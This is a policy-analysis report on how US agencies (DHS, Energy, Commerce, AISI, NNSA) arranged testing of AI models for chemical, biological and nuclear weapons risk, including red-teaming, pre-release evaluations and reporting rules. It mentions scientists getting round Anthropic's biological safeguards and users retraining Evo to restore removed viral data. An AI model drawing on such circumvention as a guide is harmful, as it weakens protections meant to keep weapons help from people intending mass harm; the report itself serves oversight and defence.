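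CWMD also pointed to "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, and thought that these, combined with wider use of AI, could make deliberate and accidental harm more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a large gap that remained in the biological rules two years later. Only the Federal Select Agent Program carries enforceable legal penalties, and it covers only certain agents and toxins. On chemical security, Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that she would like the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards back. These were security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, and Congress let them lapse in 2023.

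Finally, the United States had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research and development. Callahan thought the scattered laws were a weakness but also a strength, because several agencies could address a problem in different ways. She mentioned export controls, foreign investment reviews, privacy law and intellectual property. Export controls could plausibly keep a dangerous tool from some people, but copyright seems unlikely to stop someone planning a mass poisoning.

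### The recommendations

CWMD's most specific recommendation was to set federal evaluation standards for large language models, consisting of "questions or lines of questioning and thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop remarked that it was not immediately clear what this would entail. At the least, weapons experts would have to write the questions, keep them out of developers' training data, and agree on where a helpful chemistry answer becomes a dangerous one. They would also have to decide how many dangerous answers to tolerate, since a model that refuses a request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. Questions only suit models that answer in words, so they would not work for most biological design tools.

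The office also proposed a standard framework under which third parties would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards. It was to build on the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. Developers would have to give outside testers access to unfinished models early enough to act on the results. The framework would also need someone to receive the hazard reports and someone with the power to delay a launch after a bad result. Without that power, it would mainly gather information, which was CWMD's stated purpose for it.

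CWMD recommended that the government train evaluators and red teams in CBRN threats, including particular high-risk materials and ways of spreading them, so that they could recognise what they were testing for. Trainees would need background checks or security clearances. This is probably the most useful recommendation on the list, because it directly addresses the shortage of expertise that the office had found. The training would require money, instructors and federal sponsors for the clearances. It would also increase the number of private employees who know how to disperse a toxic agent, which is a good reason to vet them.

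For source code and model weights, CWMD wanted the government to support "granular release practices", which let a developer publish some parts of a model and restrict others. A developer could release the code but keep the weights, or give the weights only to vetted laboratories. This approach needs agreed criteria for each level of access before release, because a developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. It also fails if someone steals the weights. MeriTalk reported a companion recommendation on guarding against leaks and theft, including training on insider threats.

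Accounts differ on how much the office worried about open models. Axios presented the report as supporting officials who warn against them, but Callahan told Nover that open models were not its focus and that she cared more about what data had gone into a model. Her account fits the recommendation better, because the recommendation would help developers decide what to release without forbidding any release.

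Her interest in data led to the boldest proposal. CWMD wanted criteria for excluding or protecting sensitive chemical and biological data, such as sequences linked to disease or toxicity, in the public databases on which AI could train. Someone would have to decide which sequences qualify, and biologists find that hard, because what a sequence does depends heavily on its context. Much of the material is also public already, as Callahan acknowledged. There are two further difficulties:

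- The data may be useful. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that leaving harmful agents out of the training data may make a model worse at beneficial work such as designing vaccines.
- Users can put the data back. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites Evo, a model trained on genomes, whose developers had removed harmful viral data. Users were able to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further on such data themselves.

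Excluding the data would therefore make misuse harder for a novice but would do little to stop a competent biologist who has the data and a copy of the model.

CWMD wanted suppliers of the tools and data that remained available to verify who their customers are and whether they have a legitimate purpose, a practice banks call "know your customer". The checks would apply to high-risk services such as biological design tools and software that works out how to synthesise a chemical. Callahan also had in mind the subscription databases that professional scientists use. Suppliers can block the wrong people. According to the National Academies, the developers of AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins, had planned to stop people using it to design certain viral sequences, and they initially shut out expert researchers who wanted it for an mpox vaccine. The researchers got access after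 several weeks. Checks can also fail to keep people out. The Congressional Research Service says Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got round its biological safeguards, including its limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm.

CWMD also recommended "safe harbor" reporting. Callahan told Nover that she wanted people in laboratories and companies to speak up if an order looked wrong or if they had accidentally created something dangerous. In return, the government would not prosecute or sue them. She conceded that this protection might need regulation. It probably would, because an office that runs detection programmes cannot promise immunity on behalf of prosecutors.

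The last main recommendation was "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and CBRN. Nuclear weapons information already has its own statute and a department responsible for it. Chemistry and biology have no equivalent, so two agencies might disagree about whether the same model output is classified. AI makes this harder because a model can assemble harmless public facts into something that looks sensitive, which Callahan called a mosaic. Agencies would have to agree on when the assembled information becomes classified and how to treat a company whose model produced it.

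### The report and its assignment

CWMD distinguished between types of AI model, as the order had directed. Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) reported that CWMD had identified distinct kinds of model that might enable or worsen chemical or biological threats, and the recommendations treat chatbots separately from biological design tools and from foundation models built for chemistry or biology. Neither the press coverage nor Callahan's interviews mention a ranking of these types by danger or name a particular model as dangerous.

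They mention no test results either. The evidence seems to have come from published research and from what developers, evaluators and other experts told the office, as was likely given the order's sequence of deadlines. Callahan's statement that AI had not yet made these weapons easier to create was therefore an expert judgement. It was probably sound in mid-2024, but outsiders could not check it against data.

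The order had invited proposals for regulation, but CWMD mostly recommended voluntary practice. Callahan told Nover that her office was not asking for new authorities or regulations "in the first instance", but might reconsider if it found gaps. She cited the view of Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, that regulation is backward-looking and may not keep up with technology. She said on the podcast that the office did not recommend that the government red-team private models. It wanted to give developers the benchmarks and let them test their own models, and the AI Safety Institute would share the government's expertise with them in unclassified form.

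Callahan's argument for this approach is weaker than it sounds. She had worked on online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies adopted voluntary rules to avoid legislation. The standards were loose and there was no real enforcement, so everyone applied them differently, which led to a "race to the bottom". Her remedy for AI was to write better standards, but that doesn't address the lack of enforcement. A company under commercial pressure can ignore a precise voluntary standard just as it can ignore a vague one. Callahan did suggest that a company that broke its commitments might face civil penalties, but that threat would have little effect on companies that had made none.

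There was a better argument for going slowly than this analogy. In June 2024 there was no agreed test for biological or chemical risk that a law could require companies to pass.

### What followed

The recommendations were not binding. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that CWMD would explore how to carry them out through existing coordination groups led by the White House, and Callahan spoke of an implementation plan. The first large opportunity to act on them was NSM-25, the national security memorandum of October 2024. The National Academies report lists the memorandum's biological tasks. The table lists the main recommendations beside the nearest federal action.

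| CWMD's recommendation | Nearest later action |
|---|---|
| Standard questions and thresholds | NSM-25 told the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on measuring abilities relevant to biological weapons |
| Third-party testing before release | NSM-25 told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models |
| Common guidance on classification | NSM-25 ordered a roadmap for classified tests of chemical and biological risk, but no common rules on what to classify |
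| Protection of sensitive data | NSM-25 ordered meetings with universities and publishers to develop voluntary standards for publishing models and datasets |
| More oversight of cloud labs | NSM-25 backed the development of ways to screen their orders |
| Customer checks | Federal policies of April 2024 and November 2026 on suppliers of synthetic DNA |
| Threat training for evaluators, graduated release of weights, safe harbor | No federal programme or rule publicly known |

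It is hard to say how much of this was due to CWMD, because Executive Order 14110 had already called for both the memorandum and the DNA policy, and the first DNA policy came out in the same month that CWMD submitted its report. In one respect, the White House went further than CWMD had advised, as NSM-25 gave the government itself a role in testing private models. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, and an order to produce guidance or a roadmap does not show that the work was completed.

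Customer checks made the most progress, though they apply more to DNA than to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy of November 5, 2026 requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that verify the customer and the sequence. These duties fall on suppliers and buyers, and not necessarily on the developers of the AI tools that design sequences. CWMD had also wanted checks earlier, when a customer asks for access to the tool.

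Its finding about the missing legal framework was still accurate in November 2026, when the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had enacted no law giving federal agencies broad authority to regulate AI, either in general or in biology.

### The National Academies study

The biosecurity study that the order required took longer. The National Academies announced the result in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) on March 14, 2025, almost two months after Trump revoked the order. The Defense Department sponsored the study.

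The committee's subject was narrower than CWMD's. It studied AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that predict protein structures or propose new sequences. It mainly considered whether they could help someone design an agent that spreads from person to person, but chose to consider smaller, local threats as well. It left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as a possible future way to operate the specialised tools. As a result, neither report produced under the order measured how much a chatbot helps a novice, although a model that helps novices was the order's first example of a dangerous model.

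Committee members reviewed published research and heard from experts at three public meetings between August and October 2024. They had no access to classified information and did not attempt a threat assessment, which would have meant considering who might want to attack and how. They asked what AI adds to the abilities biologists already have, and called the difference ∆AI. To assess the wider risk, they used a framework the Academies had published in 2018. It covers how usable a technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and what defenders could do in response.

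The committee divided biological engineering into four repeating steps: design, build, test and learn. It found that AI helps most with having ideas and designing, and to some extent with learning from the results. It does not necessarily make building and testing easier, and someone still has to do both in a laboratory, because a design may simply not work. The National Academies reached different conclusions about three kinds of design:

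1. Toxins and other single molecules. Existing tools could already design and redesign them, and some of the designs might slip past the screening that DNA suppliers carry out. A toxin does not reproduce, so the harm would probably be local.
2. Changes that make a known pathogen more harmful. Tools might predict a few specific features linked to virulence. They were limited by scarce data and by the number of interacting genes and evolutionary pressures involved.
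3. An entirely new virus. No available tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

The more dangerous the product, the less AI could contribute to it. The committee attributed this pattern to the available data. AlphaFold succeeded because scientists had spent decades depositing protein structures in a public, standardised database, and it learned from about 200,000 of them. No comparable database existed for what makes a virus virulent or transmissible. A new collection of data should therefore be a warning sign of a new capability, and the committee based its main recommendation on this reasoning.

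The National Academies study recommended an "if-then" strategy to the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, in which thresholds agreed in advance would trigger each response. The two bodies should watch for particular datasets and test for the abilities that each might make possible. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the two bodies should evaluate whether AI models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they should assess the risk of a bioweapon.

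This is a better plan than guessing what models will do in five years, and it helps testers decide what to examine first. But it depends on knowing what data exist, and a company or foreign laboratory may assemble a dataset without telling anyone. The committee also left the agencies to set the thresholds.

CWMD wanted to keep some sensitive sequences out of open databases, while the National Academies committee urged the government to fund more public biological data in a form that AI can use. Both positions are reasonable, and they would not conflict for most biological data. They would conflict over the datasets on the committee's own watch list, such as viral sequences linked to records of how outbreaks spread, which would be useful to an attacker for the same reason they would be useful in vaccine research.

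### Later evidence

The committee's finding about new viruses was the first of its findings to need qualifying. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in a preprint that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. They used a small, very well-studied phage as a template, and phages cannot infect people, so this is some way from designing a human pathogen from scratch. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress in biological AI tools as steady and incremental in its review of spring 2026.

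Chatbots, which the committee had left out of its study, advanced more quickly. CSIS collected the evidence from the first half of 2025. In February OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April researchers from SecureBio, MIT and other institutions found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had set 80% as the score at which a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee scored 91%, but the average stayed below the threshold. By July OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution.

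Those results made Callahan's comparison with an undergraduate out of date within about a year. They are less decisive about her other point, that making a weapon remains hard, because a troubleshooting test measures answers rather than laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service made a similar point about AI-generated designs in November 2026, noting that someone has to synthesise and evaluate them before anyone knows whether they are practically useful.

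## How Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security divided the testing

Executive Order 14110 gave three departments overlapping jobs. Energy was to build tests for dangerous models, Homeland Security was to assess the danger, and Commerce was to collect reports from companies, but none of them had the right to examine a company's model. During 2024 they worked out an arrangement in which companies would have to report to one part of Commerce and could choose to let another part test their models. Energy and Homeland Security would supply the weapons expertise.

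### What companies had to report

Commerce assigned compulsory reporting to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. According to its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

The companies had to send the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons and describe what they had done in response. The order did not require chemical or nuclear results, but BIS described the reporting requirement more broadly. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) lists three kinds of information that developers had to provide, on training, model weights and red-team results. The bureau's notice lists a fourth and attributes it to the order: any other information about a model's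 safety or about risks to national security, which is broad enough to include a chemical or nuclear test.

A single survey goes out of date quickly, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed regular reporting on September 9, 2024, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. Each quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have a similar duty. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company whose activity had stopped would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

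The proposed quarterly reporting rule used only the order's general threshold. It omitted the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that the order had set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a DNA model trained with 10^24 operations would not have triggered a report. BIS planned to cover such models in "a separate survey", but it is unclear whether it ever sent one.

Few companies would have had to report at first. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below 10^26 operations, so the early reports would mostly have been about plans.

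### The legal argument and the outcome

The bureau's power came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore justified the rule largely as a study of the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment were adopting AI, so the government needed to know who was building the best models and how reliable those models were. Its last point was the danger of an adversary using a model to develop weapons. BIS gave safety and misuse more prominence in the press release, which Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) quoted.

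The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected that the Act was an emergency statute and that BIS was using it outside an emergency, for purposes not directly related to defence production. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, for the Institute for Law & AI, considered this a fair policy objection but a weak legal one. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during an energy crisis.

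Bullock conceded that an open-ended reporting duty was new. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry, including a study of artificial intelligence in 1994. He still thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because it would probably have to come from one of the AI companies, and none seemed interested. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI asked it to limit what it collected and how it used the answers, but neither opposed compulsory reporting. This made a court challenge less likely but did not settle whether the rule was lawful.

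Bullock valued the rule because, unlike the companies' voluntary promises to share safety information, it carried possible civil and criminal penalties. He expected BIS to adopt some version of it unless the next administration scrapped it. No final rule seems to have followed. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. According to CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, and BIS also held its survey power under an older executive order, so it could probably still legally request these reports, though it was no longer instructed to collect them.

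Even if BIS had finished the rule, the reports would not automatically have reached the people testing models. The Act treats companies' answers as confidential, and BIS proposed no procedure for passing them to Energy or to Commerce's own testers. Each report would also have been only the company's account of its model, which the government could not check without access to the model itself.

### The memorandum between Energy and Commerce

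Commerce's testers worked at the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the department had set up within NIST to evaluate advanced models and publish guidance. AISI had no nuclear weapons experts. Energy did, but it lacked AISI's mandate to talk to companies. The two departments tried to solve both problems with their *Memorandum of Understanding*.

Geraldine Richmond, Energy's under secretary for science, signed the agreement with Commerce on July 22, 2024, four days before her department's testbed plan was due. Jill Hruby, the head of NNSA, also signed for Energy, and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, signed for Commerce on August 22. The two departments had meant to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing, but waited until October 30, exactly a year after Biden signed the order.

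They divided the evaluations by subject and by secrecy:

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads; Energy also performs them | Energy performs them |
| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

The nuclear row follows from the Atomic Energy Act. The chemical and biological row is less clear-cut, because both departments could run unclassified tests on the same model and neither was designated to lead the classified ones. In its announcement, the Department of Energy listed developing classified chemical and biological evaluations among the agreement's key focus areas, which suggests that this work was at an early stage, well behind the nuclear testing.

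Commerce also led negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. This was sensible, since a company would rather negotiate with one agency than several, and may be less wary of a standards agency than of a nuclear weapons agency. The memorandum still left each department free to work with anyone else, and NNSA was already testing Claude through its own arrangement with Anthropic.

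Energy agreed to brief Commerce staff on classified results "as necessary and appropriate", if they had security clearances and a need to know. AISI could therefore obtain a model from a company and pass it to Energy for testing, yet have only a few employees who were allowed to learn what problems Energy found. Energy also agreed to make its best effort to give Commerce access to Energy's supercomputers and to classified cloud-based testbeds. Commerce would connect Energy with foreign governments and outside evaluators.

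The memorandum created no legally binding obligations and transferred no money, so each department had to do its share with its existing funds and staff. It was to run for five years, until August 2029, but either department could leave on 30 days' notice. Helena Fu of Energy and Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, were to coordinate the work and meet at least once a year. The two departments expected to meet more often, and they needed to, because companies were releasing several important models a year.

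The departments cited their own statutes as authority for the agreement. They mentioned the order as background but could have signed without it.

On August 29, 2024, a week after Locascio signed, AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models for testing before and after release. Unlike the reports to BIS, this access was voluntary.

### What NSM-25 added

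The Department of Homeland Security had no part in the memorandum between Energy and Commerce. Its role became clearer on October 24, 2024, when Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which the order had called for. NSM-25 largely adopted the division of work that Energy and Commerce had already agreed on, and added deadlines and recipients.

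AISI became the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing. It was to lead unclassified testing before release for risks including biology, chemistry and hacking, while Energy kept nuclear risk. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer. All agencies that tested models had to give AISI their results within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information, which covered most of what NNSA might find.

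The President told AISI to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to assess whether the models could help with "biological and/or chemical weapons", so AISI could comply by testing for biological weapons alone.

NNSA's assignment was more detailed. It had to seek to develop a system for rapidly testing models for nuclear and radiological risk, using Restricted Data and classified information about threats. The system was to include:

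- automated sets of questions, which NNSA would update regularly;
- an interface through which experts could question a model themselves;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models quickly and securely into its facilities, whether they belonged to the government, had open weights or were a company's property.

The last item addressed the difficulty of lending a model to a classified laboratory. The company has to trust that nobody will copy the weights, and negotiating the terms can take longer than running the test. Once NNSA had a model at the right level of classification, it had 30 days to complete its first evaluation. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training). Testing after fine-tuning is sensible because a model that is poor at nuclear physics may improve when trained on the right material. The 30 days did not start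 until the model arrived, and NSM-25 gave NNSA no power to demand one.

For chemistry and biology, the President first required Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, covering which tests to run first, how to protect the information and how to keep the tests going. They also had to make sure that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. This concern was reasonable because treaties bar the United States from developing biological and chemical weapons, and a secret government programme to test how well an AI model can design a pathogen could look like weapons research to another country.

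Energy was then to set up a pilot project, within 60 days of the roadmap, with the experts and facilities to carry out such tests. Homeland Security would advise on whether a proposed test was feasible, supply information about threats, help interpret the results and suggest ways to reduce the risk. This role suited Homeland Security, which knew about attackers and emergency response but had no national laboratories like Energy's. The department had moved from writing the main assessment in early 2024 to advising on other departments' tests.

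NSM-25 set its deadlines in days from signing. These are the ones that bear on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:

| Deadline | Days | Who had to act | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 | 120 | Energy, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid nuclear and radiological testing |
| April 22, 2025 | 180 | AISI | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release |
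| April 22, 2025 | 180 | AISI | Issue guidance for developers, including on biological and chemical weapons |
| April 22, 2025 | 180 | Energy | Use the new system for first evaluations of a frontier model |
| April 22, 2025 | 180 | National Science Foundation | Seek to convene universities and publishers on standards for publishing biological and chemical models |
| May 22, 2025 | 210 | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
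| June 21, 2025 | 240 | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and others | Support the use of AI and supercomputers for biosecurity, such as screening DNA orders |
| July 21, 2025 | 270 | Energy | Set up the pilot for classified chemical and biological tests |
| July 21, 2025 | 270 | AISI | Send the President a first yearly report on its findings |
| July 21, 2025 | 270 | Energy | Send the President a first yearly report on nuclear and radiological tests |
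| April 17, 2026 | 540 | White House science, security and pandemic offices | Write guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

All these dates fell after January 20, 2025, when Trump took office and revoked the order. NSM-25 remained formally in force until June 2026, but the officials who designed it would not be there to make sure anyone met the deadlines.

The order's timetable had made this likely. Even if Biden had signed NSM-25 on July 26, 2024, the day its draft was due, the 120-day deadline for NNSA's testing system would have fallen in November, and the 180-day deadlines would have fallen on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office.

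The two yearly reports would have been an important improvement on the order, which named no recipient for Energy's findings. Energy had to summarise each nuclear or radiological evaluation for the President, recommend whether corrective action was needed, such as steps to stop a model from disclosing Restricted Data, and judge whether its testing methods were good enough. AISI had to do much the same for tests that it ran or that others shared with it, and neither report had to be public.

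### The first published tests and the TRAINS task force

AISI and its British counterpart had already tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024, two days before Biden signed NSM-25. According to NIST's summary, the two institutes had access for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. This was an advance on NNSA's known tests of Claude, which started with a model already on sale.

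The two institutes published a technical report on November 19. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), they tested four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that only the American results on biology were public, so outsiders could not see whether the British tests agreed.

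On biology, the model performed about as well as the other models the testers compared it with. Its results with bioinformatic tools, which are programs for analysing biological data such as DNA sequences, attracted more attention. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails*, a commentary by an advocacy group, argued that the model's performance with these tools was alarming. Whether or not it was, the testers were right to try them. A language model, like a person, is bad at counting letters in a long DNA sequence, but a program can do the counting for it. Testing the chatbot alone might therefore understate what it could do for someone with a laptop and free software.

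The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, again before its release, and published the results in December. This time NIST listed three areas, with no separate test of safeguards. For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research tasks such as reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Anyone can repeat the LAB-Bench test. But its questions are about ordinary biology, so a tester has to infer how useful the model would be to someone making a weapon, as with the harmless tasks planned at Los Alamos. Unlike the Los Alamos plan, LAB-Bench is only a written test.

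Neither published test covered nuclear weapons, which were Energy's responsibility, or included chemical weapons as a separate subject. By the end of 2024, AISI had tested two models before their release. This arguably met NSM-25's requirement four months early, although AISI tested the first model before the memorandum was issued.

On November 20, the day after the Claude report, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a standing group to share the work (U.S. Department of Energy, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, 2024). AISI chaired it, and its first members came from the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects including chemical, biological,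 radiological and nuclear security.

The TRAINS task force met a real need by bringing in the military, Homeland Security and the government's medical researchers, since the earlier agreements were only between Energy and Commerce. Including ten laboratories was also encouraging, because biological expertise is spread more widely across them than nuclear weapons design is. The announcement listed Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency as a participant but not its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had written the report to the President only months before. The office may have taken part anyway.

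The announcement did not mention a budget, a schedule or any authority over the members. AISI could chair the meetings but could not order Energy to test a model or make a company supply one.

### One model's path through the arrangement

To see how the order, the BIS reporting rule and NSM-25 would have worked together, suppose that Trump had left the order in place, BIS had adopted its rule unchanged, and the agencies had met the deadlines in NSM-25. A company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, starting in May 2025, and to release it on November 3.

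The company has to notify BIS by April 15, 2025, because the planned run exceeds 10^26 operations. If BIS sends its questions that day, the answers are due by May 15. BIS learns about the training plans and how the company will protect the weights, but it gets no test results because the model does not exist yet. Reporting is compulsory, and the company would face penalties for refusing. A run using half as much computing would have been under the threshold, and the company would not have had to report it.

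In September, with training over, the company's own red team tests whether the model helps with biological weapons. Meanwhile, AISI asks the company for access on behalf of both departments. This is the most important point at which its consent is needed, because the company can refuse. It can also agree to lend the model for only a week, or supply only the version trained to decline dangerous requests, from which AISI would learn much less.

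In early October, the company agrees, and AISI tests the model on chemistry and biology using unclassified questions. AISI's staff see the questions and answers and can show them to the company. Homeland Security can explain which findings would matter to a real attacker. If British testers also take part, the company has to agree to that separately.

NNSA needs a copy of the model on a classified system, so the company has to consent again, this time to transferring its most valuable property or running the model in a secure cloud. If the copy arrives on October 1, NNSA has until October 31 to finish its first evaluation. Its cleared experts see the full answers. A few AISI employees may hear the conclusions if they have clearances, but most of the company's engineers can receive only an unclassified description of the problem. NNSA would need terms that allow it to fine-tune the model and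 test it again.

In the same month, Energy's pilot project could run classified chemical and biological tests on the copy of the model it already holds, if the agreement with the company covers them. Homeland Security would help decide whether the tests were feasible and what the results meant. As with the nuclear results, the testers could not show the company's engineers the worst answers.

The company's next quarterly notice to BIS is due on October 15. Even if BIS replies with questions at once, the company has until November 14 to answer, so it can report the results of its own September tests 11 days after the public gets the model. The proposed rule did not require a company to report before a release or to wait for BIS to read the answers.

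Suppose that in late October NNSA finds that the model gives real help with a difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. NNSA would tell the company mainly through AISI, and the national security adviser might also hear of it. The company might retrain the model, add a filter, ask NNSA to test it again, or postpone the launch. It might also decide that the finding is too vague to act on and release the model on November 3 as planned, and this arrangement would give none of the agencies the power to stop the release.

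After the release, Energy and AISI would include the model in their next yearly reports to the President. The public would see only what AISI or the company chose to publish, which for Claude and o1 did not include any nuclear results. Testing could continue, and it would be easier if the company had released the weights, because Energy could then download a copy and run it on a classified system without asking permission. By then, however, it would be too late to keep the model from anyone else.

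## What stayed nonpublic, and why

Little of the government's testing is publicly documented. Some records are classified, some are confidential because they contain company secrets or advice for the President, and some may never have existed. The table therefore separates records that someone has described as classified from those that merely have no known public version.

| Item | Evidence that it exists | Status |
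|---|---|---|
| Energy's plan for tools and testbeds | The White House announced in July 2024 that agencies had finished all the tasks due that month | No public text known; not known to be classified |
| Energy's question sets and tools | Energy officials have confirmed the red-teaming | Withheld; classified wherever they contain Restricted Data |
| NNSA's nuclear test results | Anthropic and NNSA have confirmed the tests | Withheld; Anthropic receives only high-level metrics |
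| Energy's chemical and biological test results | Los Alamos announced a plan in 2024; Energy called its CBRN red-teaming "ongoing" | No public results known; unclear which tests Energy finished |
| The AI Safety Institute's biology results | Its own reports | Published for two models in 2024 |
| Companies' filings to Commerce | Commerce sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 | Withheld as confidential; not known to be classified |
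| Energy's report on nuclear threats from AI | Callahan and an Energy spokesperson mentioned it in 2024 | Described as classified; not known to have been finished |
| NSM-25's annex | The public text of NSM-25 | Classified |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | NSM-25 ordered it by May 2025 | Not known to have been produced |
| Energy's yearly nuclear and radiological assessment, mainly NNSA's work | NSM-25 ordered the first by July 2025 | Not known to have been produced |

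The Department of Homeland Security made its report to the President public in June 2024, and published accounts give no reason to think that a longer, secret version exists.

NSM-25 certainly had an annex, but outsiders can mostly only guess at its contents. The White House described it in one sentence as covering further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. It may or may not have covered testing models for weapons risk. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for a new classified annex to replace it within 90 days, by September 3. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention testing models for chemical, biological or nuclear risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether President Trump dropped the subject or moved it into the annex.

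### Nuclear secrecy

A test of a model's knowledge of weapon design needs an answer key, and an accurate key is a list of true statements about weapon design. The key may therefore be Restricted Data even if its author took every question from public sources. A transcript in which an expert has marked the model's answers may be Restricted Data for the same reason. The Department of Energy would have to declassify either document under the Atomic Energy Act before anyone could publish it.

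Even scores can leak the key if people know the questions. Suppose that a test has three yes-or-no questions, and that three models with downloadable weights take it:

- Model A answers yes, yes, yes and gets two right.
- Model B answers yes, yes, no and gets one right.
- Model C answers yes, no, yes and gets one right.

Only one answer key fits all three scores: no, yes, yes. Anyone who can put the questions to the models can therefore work out the answers, even though no model got full marks and nobody published the key. A longer test would take more scores to work out. If the questions stay secret, however, a total score reveals almost nothing about how to build a bomb.

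The statute therefore explains why NNSA withholds its questions, answer keys and transcripts, but not obviously why the public has never seen even a one-line conclusion about Claude. In 2024 Axios attributed Anthropic's silence to the testing's sensitivity, which doesn't mean every finding is classified.

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so it isn't an atomic weapon, and most information about making one probably falls outside the definition of Restricted Data. Keeping NNSA's radiological results secret would therefore require an ordinary decision to classify them.

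### Other reasons for withholding

Biology and chemistry have no counterpart to Restricted Data, so a test result in those fields is classified only if an official decides it should be, under rules the President sets by executive order. CWMD had wanted common guidance for those decisions.

An agency can instead mark a result as controlled unclassified information. In their 2024 memorandum, the U.S. Departments of Energy and Commerce planned to mark sensitive material before sharing it with each other. They also expected to exchange companies' proprietary information, and left it to their lawyers and coordinators to negotiate any agreement needed to limit its distribution. A biology result that contained no military secret could therefore stay nonpublic because it revealed something about a company's unreleased model.

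Keeping companies' filings confidential under the Defense Production Act makes sense for security as well as commercial reasons. The survey covered how companies protect their model weights, and the answers would be useful to someone trying to steal the weights.

Advice to the President is often confidential even when it contains no secrets, though he can choose to release it. CWMD's report was unclassified, but the public still waited about two months for it. The Energy Department's yearly assessment was also meant for the President.

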